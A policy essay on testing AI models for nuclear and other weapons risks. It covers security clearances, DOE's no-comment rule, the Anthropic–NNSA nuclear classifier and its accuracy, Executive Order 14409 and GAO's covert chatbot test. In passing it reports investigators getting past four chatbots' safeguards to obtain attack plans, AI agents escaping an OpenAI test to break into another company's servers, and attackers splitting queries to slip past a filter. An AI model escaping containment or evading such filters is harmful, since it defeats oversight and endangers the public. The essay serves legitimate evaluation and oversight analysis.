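No American law makes biological knowledge secret as soon as it is created. The government can classify biological information that it owns or pays for, such as intelligence on a foreign weapons programme, but the Code of Federal Regulations lists biology and medicine among the sciences presumed to be unclassified.

The government's position is much weaker in biology, as a 2011 dispute over bird flu shows. Two research groups had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board, recommended, but could not require, that the journals leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. The board changed its mind after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

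Virologists therefore seldom need a clearance to grade a model's answers. But no law requires evaluators to protect those answers as state secrets, even when the answers are as dangerous as some classified nuclear information.

### From sponsor to clearance

Suppose a national laboratory wants Helen Marsh, a fictional American physicist, to test AI models on weapons questions. She can't apply for a clearance herself, so the laboratory has to sponsor her by showing that the job requires access to classified information. She normally has to be a US citizen. Before it sends the request, the laboratory contacts her references and recent employers and gives her a drug test.

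Marsh then fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check her answers. They rely mostly on records for the lower level, but for the higher one they also interview her and people who know her. This goes well beyond the criminal checks that private evaluators use.

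The Energy Department decides whether to grant the clearance. Its officials apply government-wide guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, drugs and honesty. They consider the whole record, so an old debt does not necessarily disqualify an applicant. If they intend to refuse Marsh a clearance, they must give her their reasons, and she can ask for a hearing.

The department has two clearance levels of its own, L and Q. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) compares an L to the Defense Department's Secret clearance and a Q to its Top Secret. The comparison is less exact for Restricted Data, because an L holder can see only Restricted Data marked Confidential, the lowest of three grades. Marsh would need a Q for anything marked Secret or above, which includes most weapon design.

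After she is cleared, automated checks replace the old practice of reinvestigating everyone every few years. An FBI service called Rap Back keeps her fingerprints and reports changes to her criminal record, an official said at a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. According to the minutes, the Energy Department reinvestigates people only when it can't resolve an alert or something they reported about themselves.

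### How long it takes and how many people fail

| People or stage covered | Cases counted | Secret or L | Top Secret or Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Department contractors, whole process, 2025 | Fastest 90% | About 93 to 110 days | About 153 to 187 days |
| Defense contractors, whole process, reported September 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
| Investigation stage only, April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

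The first row comes from charts the Energy Department showed to NISPPAC, the second from official figures reported by ClearanceJobs, and the third from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* (2026). Marsh can expect to wait at least five months for a Q. The "fastest 90%" leaves out the slowest cases, which probably include many people with foreign relatives or years abroad, and many scientists fit that description.

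For defense contractors, the decision on a clearance now takes longer than the investigation before it. At Top Secret level, the investigation takes 97 days on average and the decision takes another 126.

In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), Congress's auditors at GAO examined data from seven agencies, including the Energy Department, and found that 86% of the figures on how long clearances took were inaccurate. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials said they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

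The head of the Defense Department's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure isn't specific to the Energy Department and, like the refusal rate for pathogen laboratories, it leaves out anyone deterred from applying. The office also reviews the letters that explain why the government means to refuse or revoke a clearance. In a year it rejected 90 of 1,024 letters, about one in eleven, as factually or legally wrong.

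An evaluator in a hurry will look for someone who already has a clearance. Within the Defense Department, accepting a worker whom another office has vetted takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

### Need to know, rooms and computers

A Q clearance makes Marsh eligible to see nuclear secrets, but under the need-to-know rule she can see a particular secret only if her work requires it. The Energy Department also sorts its most sensitive weapons data into categories that require separate approval. One covers complete weapon designs, and another covers crude devices that terrorists might build. Even a veteran weapons designer may therefore lack the approval needed for a test about terrorism.

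She also has to work in an approved room, with controlled entry and no personal phones. Uncleared visitors need an escort, and staff put classified papers away before the visitors come in. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that official approval of some facilities takes 12 to 18 months. They blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organisation and disagreements over how to stop electronic equipment from leaking signals.

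The computer also needs its own authorisation. Under the Defense Department's programme, authorising a contractor's classified system takes 64 days on average. Such systems are cut off from the public internet, so Marsh can't use a model through its developer's website. Someone has to install the model on approved machines or offer it through a cloud service built for classified information, as happened when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude.

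Congress has authorised a pilot scheme that may soon let small companies and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own. This would help a university group that has cleared staff but nowhere for them to do classified work, though each person would still need a clearance and a need to know.

### Why a cleared expert can't grade on a laptop

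Outside the approved room, Marsh has to be careful when discussing even public information. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) forbids cleared people to tell an uncleared person whether classified information in public sources is accurate, or even that it is classified. A comment is any activity that would let an uncleared person find or confirm the information. Writing "correct" in the margin of a public article counts as a comment, although reading the article does not.

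Suppose, as a harmless example, that the paint colour of a retired warhead is classified. A developer emails Marsh its model's answer that the warhead was green, and asks her to mark it right or wrong on her own laptop. If eight colours are plausible, marking the answer right reveals the secret, while marking it wrong narrows the possibilities to seven. If the developer sends eight answers, one for each colour, her marks are certain to reveal it.

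Marsh can still give away classified information if she leaves the question blank but marks everything else. The Department of Energy warns that selective use of "no comment" can confirm that something is classified, and advises staff to give the same reply to any question in a sensitive area. Reporting only a total score can also reveal her mark on the question. If 19 of 20 answers are easy to check from public sources, anyone can subtract the marks for those answers from her total and learn how she marked the twentieth.

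The policy was written for public documents, before chatbots were in common use, and a model's private answer is not exactly "open literature". Marsh would still disclose a classified fact by confirming it to someone without a clearance, wherever the statement came from. Her written correction might also be a classified document stored on an unapproved laptop, and the government could order the drive destroyed.

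According to training slides from EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, the policy still lets people discuss some aspects of their work. Marsh can comment in her official role on facts she knows are unclassified. She could grade a set of questions on basic reactor physics if someone had first removed any that touched on classified information. An uncleared professor could grade the warhead question freely, but would have to guess whether the answer was right.

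### Review before publication

Before Marsh can publish what she found, the Energy Department has to review the text. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this for anything that might contain Restricted Data, even if the author took it all from public sources. Until the department finishes its review, she must protect the draft as if it contained the most sensitive information it might plausibly hold. In an evaluation report, even a table of scores by topic could show which of a model's public-looking answers were right.

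A trained reviewer compares the text with official classification guides. If no guide applies, the question goes to the director of classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it, and 90 days to rule if the information is new. That could easily take longer than the few weeks a developer allows for testing before a release. Authors can speed up the process by putting the classified part in a separate annex, which lets the rest be published.

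Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but a developer can use an NDA with its testers for all three purposes. People with access may challenge a classification they think is wrong, and the agency has to respond within 60 days. Anyone can propose that the department declassify something, but outsiders who suspect that officials have hidden a bad result will find it hard to make their case without having seen the information.

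### British vetting and UK AISI

Britain uses a ladder of checks that depends on how much secret material a person will see.

| Level | Usual access | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Routine government information | Identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, credit history and a check of MI5's records |
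| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | Long personal interview, detailed review of finances, and interviews with referees |

Government employees and contractors must pass the baseline check, which isn't formally a clearance. For the higher levels, vetting staff usually expect applicants to have lived in Britain for about five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Foreign citizens can sometimes pass a Security Check, whereas American clearances are normally limited to US citizens.

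In its job advertisements, UK AISI has asked recruits to pass a criminal record check and meet the baseline standard before they start. It has also strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, which looks for links to terrorism but doesn't by itself give access to secret files. Some posts need a higher level of clearance, which the institute states in the advertisement. This lets it hire machine-learning engineers fairly quickly and reserve the slower vetting for staff who handle intelligence or weapons information.

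Even Developed Vetting does not entitle a British scientist to see American Restricted Data. The two governments exchange some of this data under a 1958 defence agreement, for purposes both have approved. A joint test of a model's nuclear knowledge would therefore need the US government's permission as well as a vetted British scientist.

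## Testing AI models with cleared nuclear scientists

Cleared scientists can't type nuclear secrets into a developer's website, so in 2024 Anthropic provided Claude to specialists at NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear stockpile agency, who tested it on a system approved for Top Secret work. They kept the details of their findings and gave the company general guidance. The two organisations later built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. In 2026, an unrelated dispute interrupted their work.

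### A copy of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services, which runs separate data centres for Top Secret work, to prepare Claude for government use. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. NNSA's red teamers tested whether someone could misuse first Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to develop a weapon.

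Testers can raise secret subjects with a model only if its developer can't read the conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a later lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes such an arrangement at the Defense Department. Once Anthropic has supplied a model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change with use, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. If NNSA's installation worked the same way, its staff could ask classified questions without them reaching Anthropic.

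Suppose Helen Marsh, the fictional physicist with a Q clearance, asks Claude a question whose answer is classified, and Claude answers correctly. She can record the answer inside the approved room, but Anthropic might hear only that the model has become more capable in some broad area. Developers normally fix a problem by reading the conversations where it occurred. Here, Anthropic would have to act on a summary.

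Anthropic's account of the partnership also leaves out whether NNSA had a helpful-only version of the model. If NNSA tested an ordinary version, a reassuring result might show only that the model's refusals worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates the start of the formal partnership to February 2024, but the company's August 2025 announcement dates it to April 2024. Axios reports that red teaming began in April. The two sides most likely reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, since Claude 3 Sonnet didn't come out until March. But the announcement gives April as the start of the partnership itself, so one of the dates may be a mistake.

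### A filter built without sharing the data

After a year of red teaming, the partners began work on a classifier for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic compares to a spam filter. The classifier has to flag conversations about developing nuclear weapons but not those about reactors, medicine or arms control policy.

The obvious way to build such a filter would be to collect real conversations and have weapons scientists label them. Neither side could do its part. Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, and NNSA couldn't hand over the classified knowledge behind its labels. They worked around this in several steps:

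1. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may concern weapons development. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
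5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts. In the last step, NNSA's staff had to say whether a conversation looked harmful, but not whether any technical statement in it was true. The Energy Department's no-comment rule forbids them to say whether a classified statement is true.

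NNSA could list only indicators that it was willing to share outside the government. Some questions may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know a particular secret, and an indicator that identified them would reveal that secret. A filter built from NNSA's list will probably miss such questions, and Anthropic cannot find out how many there are.

### What 96% accuracy means

The overall accuracy in Anthropic's test was 96.2%, but the errors all went in one direction.

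| Type of artificial prompt | Flagged as concerning | Passed as benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerning | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Benign | 0% | 100% |

The filter let through 5.2% of concerning prompts, or about one in nineteen, and raised no false alarms. Axios first reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that the 5.2% were benign conversations the filter had flagged, and later corrected the article.

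The filter missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no errors on the benign ones. Since its overall error rate was 3.8%, about 73% of the prompts in Anthropic's test must have been concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the filter would have missed 11 or 12.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If a filter makes no mistakes on 80 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a much lower rate would matter, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. In a hypothetical month with 100,000 benign nuclear conversations and 10 dangerous ones, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones would produce 1,000 false alarms. It would also catch nine or ten of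 the dangerous conversations, so about 99% of its flags would be mistaken.

The National Research Council found the same difficulty with using polygraphs to detect spies. The consequences are milder here because a second check can clear a conversation before anyone's account is affected.

Anthropic soon saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic concedes that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to capture in artificial ones.

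Missed conversations are harder to study than false alarms. Reviewers can examine a false alarm because the filter flags it, but a dangerous conversation that the filter passes looks like all the other traffic. Anthropic's best evidence from live use is that the filter caught some of the company's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair blind test, but the red teamers were using deliberately concerning prompts, whereas a careful attacker would spread the work over several innocent-looking conversations.

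The artificial prompts are also poor evidence about subjects that NNSA left out. Anthropic based the classifier on NNSA's indicators and the test on NNSA's examples, so a subject missing from both would not have lowered the score. The classifier may also be somewhat overfitted, because Anthropic adjusted it after seeing its mistakes, and the announcement doesn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If Anthropic reused the old ones, the 94.8% is probably too high.

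A filter that catches most clumsy attempts is still worth having if it causes honest users little trouble. But the 96% measures how well the classifier reproduced NNSA's labels on a few hundred invented prompts, not the chance of stopping a weapons programme.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The order arose from a dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute was unrelated to NNSA's tests.

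NNSA soon told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. An agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The president's order made no exception for safety testing. An office that used Claude to draft letters could switch to a competitor's model and lose very little, but NNSA was testing whether Claude itself was dangerous, so it couldn't use another model instead. The public could still use Claude. Anthropic ran the classifier on its own service and could keep running it without the government's permission, but it would have needed NNSA's scientists to check any changes to it.

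Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order while the case continued. She delayed the injunction by a week, so the president's order had legal force for just under five weeks. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the president's order was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government, and that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully by following it.

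It is not publicly clear whether NNSA has resumed its red teaming. The District Court recorded the stop-work orders but not what the agency did about them after the injunction. By late August, the agencies had complied with the injunction for more than five months. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts, and officials were discussing sensitive uses of the company's Mythos model. This indirect evidence shows that NNSA was free to resume the work and makes it fairly plausible that it did.

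The injunction doesn't require any agency to work with Anthropic. The Defense Department has been moving to other suppliers, and MeriTalk reported that the switch was about two-thirds complete by June. A second lawsuit over the Pentagon's restrictions was still pending in Washington when Lin ruled. If the Energy Department also replaced Claude in its daily work, NNSA would still have reason to test the model, because the danger depends on what the public can use.

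The interruption exposed a weakness in voluntary testing. Anthropic could have withdrawn at any time, and the government could stop the work overnight for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. Most of the relevant knowledge is classified, so Anthropic couldn't hire a private consultancy to take over.

### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.6 in the same month as the president's order. The section on radiological and nuclear risk is a single paragraph. Anthropic runs no internal tests in this area and relies on NNSA, which shares "only high-level metrics and guidance". The company doesn't publish the results, although it says they inform its safeguards. It describes the partnership in general terms and doesn't say whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.6 or only earlier models.

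This is thin support for Anthropic's broad conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its higher threshold for CBRN weapons, which at that time meant giving substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources. Every country that has built nuclear weapons did so through a state programme, so nuclear evidence should matter a great deal for this threshold. But the detailed evidence in the card is about biology. Anthropic didn't run its own chemical tests either, explaining that it prioritises biological risks. Readers can examine the scores and methods for virology, but on nuclear weapons they have to trust both NNSA and Anthropic's understanding of what NNSA told it.

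Anthropic later narrowed its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. Even an alarming nuclear result would therefore not put a model over either threshold. This doesn't show that nuclear testing has ended, because the cards never included its results. But outsiders can now learn even less about nuclear risk from Anthropic's formal decisions than the little they could at the start of the year.

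### What other developers do

OpenAI has published more about its nuclear tests, but those tests could show less. In December 2024, it reported its o1 model's scores on sets of multiple-choice questions about nuclear and radiological subjects. The company said it could not draw firm conclusions about whether the model could contribute to a nuclear weapon because it had used only unclassified information. It said a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department.

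OpenAI could publish its scores because its test questions contained no secrets, but for the same reason the scores couldn't answer what people most wanted to know. People who knew the secrets tested Anthropic's model, but their results are unavailable.

OpenAI employs researchers with security clearances. In January 2025 it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. The planned uses included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI promised a selective review of these uses and advice on safety from its cleared researchers. Someone with a clearance and the right need to know could both help the laboratories use a model safely and measure what a terrorist could learn from it, but the announcement committed OpenAI only to the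 first.

In April 2025, OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it must test for. The revision kept biological and chemical weapons among the tracked categories but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which get further study but have no fixed thresholds that trigger safeguards. After this change, nuclear weapons were outside the thresholds that govern a release at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

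For Gemini 1.5 in 2024, Google DeepMind had specialists in biological, radiological and nuclear subjects write adversarial questions and grade the model's answers. Expert graders can notice a plausible mistake that a multiple-choice test would never reveal. On weapon design, though, they would have faced the same clearance rules as Marsh.

Amazon avoided the problem by choosing scenarios that didn't need weapon design, as in its trial of attack plans. That approach suits radiological weapons because they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and much of the knowledge involved is public. An ordinary health physicist can judge many of the plans. Developers therefore have less excuse for withholding radiological tests than nuclear ones. Anthropic's cards group the two together.

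### Is the filter worth anything?

Matthew Gault put the sceptics' case in an October 2025 *WIRED* article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* He pointed out that the basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old and that North Korea built one without help from a chatbot. The hardest part for most would-be builders is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a model can't supply. A model might still help someone look for material or avoid mistakes, but these are narrower dangers than an AI that builds a nuclear weapon.

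Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made the sharper objection that getting nothing dangerous from a model can't show that NNSA's questions covered the danger. The questions may have been thorough, but the result would look the same if the model had never seen any sensitive nuclear data during training. She considers such a result a poor foundation for a classifier and regards the company's assurances as security theatre.

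She is right that a clean result is little evidence of how good the questions were. It is still somewhat reassuring about that particular model, since a user can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Clean results become less reassuring as models improve, because a stronger model might work out an answer from public physics without having read it anywhere. Nobody outside the partnership knows whether the results were clean. NNSA may have found real problems, and its list of indicators may reflect them.

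Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive government data. The published arrangement partly addresses this concern, because NNSA gave Anthropic summaries and a list that the company's staff could lawfully read. Anthropic told *WIRED* that the list was controlled but not classified, so other developers could use it too. But Anthropic can also support classified projects, because the Defense Department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

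Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. He didn't find current models very worrying in most cases, but thought it prudent to prepare for what models might do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to describe its fears in more detail. He also warned that secrecy requires the public to put a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into a classifier.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to catch risks before they arrive. NNSA cites its expertise in its defence. Wendin Smith, who oversaw counterterrorism and counterproliferation there, had told Axios in 2024 that the agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", and that testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks was a national security imperative. The agency gave *WIRED* a similar answer.

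Stephenson and Khlaaf were asking how an outsider could tell a good filter from a bad one, and neither reply answers that. Both are otherwise reasonable. It makes sense to build a cheap safeguard before anyone needs it, and NNSA knows things that no private evaluator can know, though its expertise doesn't help outsiders judge the filter. Anthropic has offered its method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and those that adopt it will inherit any gaps in the list.

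NNSA could settle part of the argument without publishing any indicators. It could run the classifier inside its own secure system on a few hundred classified prompts that nobody had used to build it, then release only the percentage that the classifier missed. If it missed close to 5%, Khlaaf's objection would be much weaker. If it missed 40%, every company that had copied the classifier would know to stop relying on it, but attackers would also learn that it was weak, and NNSA might reasonably want to repair it before publishing the figure.

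## Classified government testing and who can check its results

Critics of NNSA's nuclear filter complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether it worked. In 2026 the same complaint arose about a larger programme. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which government agencies secretly test how well AI models can hack computers. The order's text doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it matters for hazardous evaluations because only people with security clearances can see the tests. A report a week later said that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models for biological and chemical risks, to stop publishing its results.

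### How Executive Order 14409 works

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 sets out a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Defense acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
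2. Officials set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

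The agencies had 60 days to set this up, and a White House official said they finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence, so a developer may refuse to take part. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

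The NSA director helps to build the benchmark and then makes what the order calls "such a determination". Read strictly, those words cover only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, takes them to cover individual models too, so that one official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. This is the more practical reading, since the order names nobody else to decide on individual models. Liu objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. If the threshold were too high, for instance, a dangerous model would skip the later steps and the public would notice nothing unusual.

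The director may also have an interest in whether a model is designated as covered. NSA's intelligence work includes breaking into foreign computer systems, and the designation can give the government up to a month with a powerful hacking tool. The order provides for rules on how agencies use the models but leaves the content of those rules open.

Thirty days is too short to clear a new expert, so the agencies have to rely on people they have already cleared. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, doubts that the agencies have enough of these people. It argues that cuts have eliminated decades of in-house expertise on cyber threats, and that the order doesn't explain how the agencies will staff the testing.

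The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners either. An excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security check or officials preferred a competitor. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the public doesn't know which partners regained access to Mythos 5 first in June or why officials chose them. In August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing.

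### The lawsuit and the 132 pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted, the legal authority for the programme and the criteria for access. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which it accepts are classified. It sued on 1 September.

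A White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, but said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government had already shared the framework with some AI companies, according to the complaint.

The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. They showed little beyond the fact that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that the group expected to agree on a schedule for more documents very soon.

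The act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and companies' confidential business information as well as classified material. The redactions therefore don't show that the framework is badly designed or that it contains military secrets.

### The limits on CAISI

Until June, CAISI had been expanding its testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department later removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

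On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which cited unnamed sources.

The pause doesn't seem to have been complete. The office's page under its present name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal*'s report. But in November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

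Politicians from both parties objected. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued in part that CAISI's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (press release from Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports.

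In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would work at the White House under Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expected the office to gain prominence and perhaps money. More money would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the office's current responsibilities, so it has little protection if the White House wants to change them.

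### CAISI's biological red teaming

The office's remit still includes "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. An Anthropic system card from early 2026, before the reported pause, describes biological red teaming by CAISI. CAISI can call on a government taskforce of specialists for such work. The taskforce's members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

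The system card gives readers Anthropic's account of CAISI's work. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Without a report from CAISI, readers have only what the developer chose to print about how many biologists took part, whether they had a helpful-only model and what they concluded. SecureBio publishes its own account, which is better.

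CAISI could report the number of testers, their fields, the hours they spent and whether they agreed with the developer's summary, without publishing any dangerous answers. Even these details would need an official review before publication if the test was classified, but an unclassified test might need only a check for hazardous details and trade secrets.

### GAO's covert test of chatbots

In the spring of 2026, investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without help from their developers. GAO released its report on 18 November. The two scenarios were a homemade bomb and an attack on the electricity grid, so the test didn't cover CBRN weapons. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four models and obtained what GAO called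 "verified, feasible attacks" from each in under 12 hours.

GAO consulted experts before choosing the scenarios. Experts also judged whether the plans were viable, according to Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026). Readers have to trust their judgement because they can't check it without the plans. GAO's public summary describes the targets only in general terms. GAO assigned the chatbots to scenarios at random and labelled them A to D, and the summary doesn't identify which chatbot produced which plan.

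The public loses fairly little by not knowing the chatbots' names here, since all four produced feasible plans. The names would matter more if two had refused, because customers could then have used the names to choose a safer product. A feasible plan is also weaker evidence of danger than the result of an uplift study, since someone might have reached the same plan with a search engine.

A major advantage of the test is its independence. GAO works for Congress and used publicly available products, so neither the White House nor the developers controlled its access. Testers of unreleased models can't rely on public access in this way.

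### Which parts need to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Like any private test, it would lose its value if the questions got into training data. Some tasks may use unpatched flaws in real software. NSA may also compare models with its own hackers, in which case the results would reveal what those hackers can do.

The government also has some reason to keep quiet about which unreleased models it holds. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. According to The Next Web, several federal officials have publicly raised a similar concern about espionage. Secrecy can make these systems harder to find, but holding fewer copies of the models and guarding them better would help more.

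None of this justifies hiding the rules. A foreign spy gains very little from reading the qualifications for a trusted partner. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. The public also can't tell whether a company got early access because it protects hospitals or because it has influence. Whether to publish the partners' names is harder to decide, because thieves could use a list to find the most capable models.

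Secrecy can also hold back safety research. Protect Democracy cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Outside researchers could study what had gone wrong, but they couldn't find out whether the government's framework tests for the same behaviour.

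### Cleared assessors and other remedies

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. The centres are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

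This could let more experts check the benchmark without a long wait for clearances. But Liu's argument for independence is mostly about the developers, and the official who most needs checking is the NSA director. NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. NSA also sponsors one of the centres on Liu's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be a poor choice to look for NSA's mistakes. A laboratory that answers to another department would be better. GAO could also review the process, since it has staff with clearances who audit classified programmes for Congress.

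Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. This proposal is the easiest to defend because the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests. But they would need some means of enforcement. Officials could at least tell a rejected company why it was rejected, as they must when they deny someone a security clearance.

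Unclassified summaries would help people without clearances if the summaries included the right numbers. Suppose NSA and an independent assessor each examine the same 20 models. Both designate the same three as covered, NSA alone designates a fourth, and the assessor alone designates a fifth. They agree that the other 15 fall below the threshold.

| | Assessor: covered | Assessor: not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
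| NSA: covered | 3 | 1 |
| NSA: not covered | 1 | 15 |

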